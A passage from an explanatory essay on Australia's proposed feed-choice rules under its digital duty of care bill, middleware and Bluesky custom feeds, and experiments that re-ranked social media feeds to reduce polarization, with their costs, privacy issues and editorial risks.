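Some critics wanted to go further and make algorithmic feeds opt-in, so that anyone who ignored the question would get the plain feed. The Australian Greens' *Greens to take on big tech as Government’s social media ban fails* (2026) announced a rival bill in April that would have done this. Most experts also preferred this approach, according to Pearlman's *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* (2026).

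The conservative opposition thinks the law goes too far. The Liberal Party of Australia's *Coalition opposes Labor’s digital duty of care bill it’s current form* warned of "sweeping powers over lawful speech, news, political debate". This criticism applies more to the law's wider duty to protect people from harm than to the feed choice, which doesn't judge any post. But the September draft, the Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), gave the minister very broad power over user tools. She could specify tools "by reference to any matter". She had to take the online safety regulator's advice before making several other kinds of rule, but this requirement didn't cover rules on tools. Under such wording, a later minister could perhaps demand a switch that favours "trusted" news. Parliament amended the bill afterwards, and the final rules will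 show whether such a demand is still possible.

UTS (2026), a university in Sydney, published a critique making the opposite complaint. According to the critique, the duty of care will probably cover harmful content and conduct, but not the risks to elections, media freedom and freedom of expression that the DSA names.

### How many people would switch

X shows the algorithmic feed by default, but about a quarter of the people who completed the study by Gauthier and colleagues had been using the chronological feed beforehand. Participants were regular users willing to join a study about X, so the share among all users may well be lower.

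People can choose very differently when they must answer a question than when they have to find a switch in a menu. When Apple made iPhone apps ask permission to track people in 2021, most people refused. But that question was written by Apple, not by the companies that wanted the data. If a platform in Australia writes its own question, it could offer a choice between "the best of what's happening" and "fewer posts". It would have a reason to steer people toward the first option, because people on a chronological feed spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 experiment. The Australian rules therefore need to fix the wording, or at least let the regulator test it.

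The plain feed also has drawbacks for speech. The man in the flooded town doesn't follow the teacher, so he would never see her picture in a feed of followed accounts. Established accounts keep their audience, while newcomers struggle to find one. The effect on readers is less clear. Facebook's chronological feed in 2020 was more politically mixed but carried more untrustworthy content, and people who leave X's algorithm still follow the accounts it led them to.

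### Feeds that anyone can build on Bluesky

Bluesky lets users replace the company's ranking entirely. Suppose a resident of the flooded town wants a feed about the river. She runs a small program that reads Bluesky's public stream of posts and keeps those that mention the river or the town. When a neighbour opens her feed, Bluesky sends her program a request with his account identifier. The program returns a list of post addresses in the order she has chosen. Bluesky then fetches the posts, removes any from accounts he has blocked, and shows the rest. He can keep her feed beside Bluesky's own and switch between them.

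She needs no special access, because posts, likes and follows on Bluesky are public. She could rank posts by date, by likes from local people or by any other rule, and she doesn't have to publish the rule.

Middleware is the general name for an independent service that plugs into a platform and selects or ranks its content. A Stanford group led by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama proposed it in 2020 as a way to reduce the power of the largest platforms without breaking them up. It probably comes closest to the diffused control over algorithms that Helberger wanted. But Facebook and X were not built to let outside services select or rank their content. In 2021 Facebook banned Louis Barclay, a British developer, after he released a browser extension that emptied the feed by unfollowing everyone at once.

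### Re-ranking feeds without the platform's help

Browser extensions have let researchers test outside rankings anyway. For an experiment published in *Science* in 2025, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues built one that briefly delayed the X feed while a language model looked for posts expressing political hostility, such as support for partisan violence or undemocratic practices. In one part of the experiment, with 727 people, the extension moved these posts down for a randomly chosen group. In the other part, with 529 people, it moved them up. After ten days, people who saw less hostility felt about 2.1 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale than their control group, and people who saw more felt about 2.5 points colder.

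That experiment lasted only ten days of an election campaign and tested one ranking on one network. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. Expert judges chose three of them from submissions by outside teams, and the researchers added two of their own. A browser extension took the top 30 to 50 items in each volunteer's feed, sent them to the researchers' server and put back a new list. The researchers randomly assigned the 9,386 volunteers to one of the five rankings or to a control group that kept the platforms' own.

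| Ranking | What it did | What judged the posts | Change in polarization index (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning | Google's Perspective software | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same and lowered insults and outrage | Google's Perspective software | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defy party stereotypes | GPT-4o | Not significant |
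| Diverse Approval | Replaced posts on social and political issues with ones that both parties' voters should value | A language model | Not significant |
| Add News | Added news, up to 15 per cent of the feed | A list of 95 outlets chosen with expert ratings | −0.044 |

Across all five, the index fell by 0.027 standard deviations, which would move an average person by about one percentile. The gap in warmth towards the two parties shrank by 1.5 points. Stray and colleagues compare this with two and a half years of the usual rise in American polarization. People became a little warmer towards the other party and a little cooler towards their own.

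The evidence for this effect is moderate. The researchers had planned ten main outcomes, and ten independent tests at the 5 per cent level have a 40 per cent chance of producing at least one false positive if there are no real effects. But they had also planned to pool the rankings, and all five had effects in the same direction. The extension worked only on computers, while most people scroll on phones, so a platform that changed its ranking for everyone might have a larger effect. The researchers found no effect on news knowledge, even from the ranking that added news, or on support for political violence.

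Time spent fell by about 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, but rose by 19 on X, so a platform may lose little by making its feed less divisive. Users reported slightly worse experiences overall, mainly under Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Stray and colleagues don't know why, but they suggest that bad news is upsetting, that surprising political posts can be unpleasant, and that the new posts may have pushed out ones people valued.

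That matters for any scheme based on choice, because neither experiment let people choose a ranking. If they could, many might drop the news that apparently softened their view of the other party, and a few would pick a feed that made them angrier. Ranking by Perspective's scores had less of this problem, since the version that lowered outrage reduced polarization without significantly worsening users' experience.

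### Data, money and privacy

An outside ranker on Facebook would need to see the posts it ranks, and many of those are visible only to friends. Even if a user agrees to share her own activity, her friends haven't agreed to share theirs. Daphne Keller, a platform law specialist at Stanford who favours middleware, raised this problem in 2021. The usual cautionary example is Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users through a quiz that only around 300,000 people had installed.

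One way to protect privacy is to run the ranking on the user's own device and block it from sending anything out, though a phone can't easily run a large model on every post. Bluesky avoids most of the privacy problem because its posts are public, but the maker of a feed can still learn who opens it and when. That list of readers is sensitive if the feed is about addiction or a banned political movement.

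Somebody also has to pay for the computing. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge recorded 196 million items, about 21,000 per participant. If judging a post cost a hundredth of a cent, the total would be $2.10 per participant for at most six months of use on a computer. A large service could judge a popular post once and reuse the result, but it would also have to cover phone use, support and many languages.

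Users could subscribe to an outside ranking service, though few people pay for something that platforms give away. Platforms could share their revenue, but the service would then depend on the company it is meant to check. Advertising would give it the same reason to chase engagement that Facebook has. Volunteers run many Bluesky feeds at their own expense, but they can lose interest and shut them down.

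### A new decision-maker

An outside ranker also makes editorial decisions that its users can't see. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge used Google's Perspective software to identify compassionate posts and OpenAI's software to identify posts that defied a stereotype. Jigsaw, the Google unit that makes Perspective, helped pay for the two rankings that used it, and several of the project's researchers work there or at other institutions with an interest in the results. Someone who installed such a ranking to avoid Elon Musk's weights on X would get Google's instead, with less public documentation than X now provides.

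A political party could also offer a feed, or pay a popular one to favour its posts. This is less dangerous on a network where users can leave a feed with one tap than a boost inside a platform's only ranking, but users will leave only if they notice the bias. An outside ranker with millions of users would hold the same editorial power as a platform's own ranking team, so it should also have to disclose who pays it, what it favours and which posts it has boosted by hand.
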